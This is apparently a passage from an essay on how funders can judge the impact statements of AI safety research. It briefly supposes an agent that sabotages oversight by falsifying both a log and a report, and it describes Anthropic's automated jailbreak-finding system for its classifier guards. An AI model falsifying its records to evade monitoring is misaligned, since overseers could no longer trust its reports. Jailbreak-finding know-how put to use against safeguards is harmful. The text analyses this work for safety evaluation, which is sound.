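The first statement has none of the six signs. Replacing "truthful" with "fair" and TruthfulQA with a bias benchmark would give an equally good statement for a different project. The original statement's one measurable promise is weak, because more capable models tend to score better on TruthfulQA anyway. The training method may still be good, but a reviewer couldn't tell from this statement.

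The second has all six, and a reviewer can call Company A now and look for the results in July. It may still be a bad project. An agent capable of serious sabotage might falsify both the log and the report, and then the program would find that they matched. Company A has agreed only to try the program, and nobody has promised to delay a release because of it. These gaps are serious, but the reviewer can see them and ask about them.

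### A goal that Anthropic reported reaching early

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets public safety goals with target dates, partly to make the company's departments work together on them. One goal, set on 19 February 2026, is about testing its classifier guards, programs meant to block dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, with hundreds of participants, that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all those participants combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. It would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

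Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. Across the 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 classifier generations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

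This goal had a deadline, a demanding comparison and a result that could have gone the other way, which is more than most theories of impact offer. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic reported on time but not whether the report was right, because Anthropic judged the result itself. It has promised a more detailed account. The goal included chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question is also slightly different from matching hundreds of people collectively, because a group may find many different jailbreaks and a defender has to deal with all of them.

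Even if the result is as good as it looks, its link to catastrophic risk still needs an argument. Finding a jailbreak makes nobody safer until Anthropic fixes the weakness. The fix then has to hold against new attacks, and attackers must be unable to get equally good help from another company's model. Anthropic hoped the method would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers, but it compared the system with bounty participants, who may be much less capable. It also acknowledges that it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

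A goal closer to the risk would measure the guards after the repairs. Anthropic could report how long outsiders need to find a new jailbreak, and how many of their jailbreaks its own system had already found. It could also address a possible harm that the public version of the goal doesn't mention, which is that an automated jailbreak finder would be very useful to anyone who stole it. (Anthropic leaves some details out of the public Roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.)

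The archive of old goals also records that Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. In October it retired the wider alignment goal that included the check and admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended.

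Dropping a redundant check is sensible, and publishing the reason is a good sign. But if a check finds nothing new, the existing reviews may be thorough, or both methods may miss the same problems. Anthropic could tell these apart by planting some bad examples in the data and seeing which method finds them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the company's wider safety policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and notes that the Roadmap can change. Anthropic also says the Roadmap can change, but promises to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. It keeps old versions public, so readers can at least see what changed. For example, it moved the deadline for one security project from May to September and explained that it had put the resources into more urgent security work.

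### Good work, badly explained

A reviewer who learns to spot cosmetic impact statements may reject good researchers who write poor statements. At NeurIPS, statements averaged 182 words when all the authors were at American institutions and 135 when all were at Chinese ones. Ashurst and colleagues suggest several reasons, including different attitudes to ethics and the difficulty of writing in a second language. If language is part of the reason, a funder who rewards full, fluent statements is partly rewarding good English.

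The detail in an impact statement also depends on a team's resources. The longest NeurIPS statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. A student working alone could hardly have matched it. The statement's length doesn't show that the paper did more to reduce catastrophic risk than any other paper that year.

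When a theory of impact lacks detail, it is best to ask for the missing facts before judging it. A researcher who writes only "I want to know why agents lie about their tests" may not have thought to mention that a colleague needs the answer by March. The reviewer can ask who wants the result, what the researcher would do if the first experiment failed, and which simpler methods they have tried. If the answers are specific, the problem was probably the writing. Exploratory researchers may have no user to name, but they should still be able to explain their question and say when they will next decide whether to continue.

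These conversations may take less time than a funder would expect. Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are good, and that judging by the statements alone would reject 5 of the good ones and 56 of the others. Calling all 61 rejected applicants for 15 minutes each would take about 15 hours. If that rescued even two or three good projects, it would be time well spent for a fund with millions of dollars to give away.
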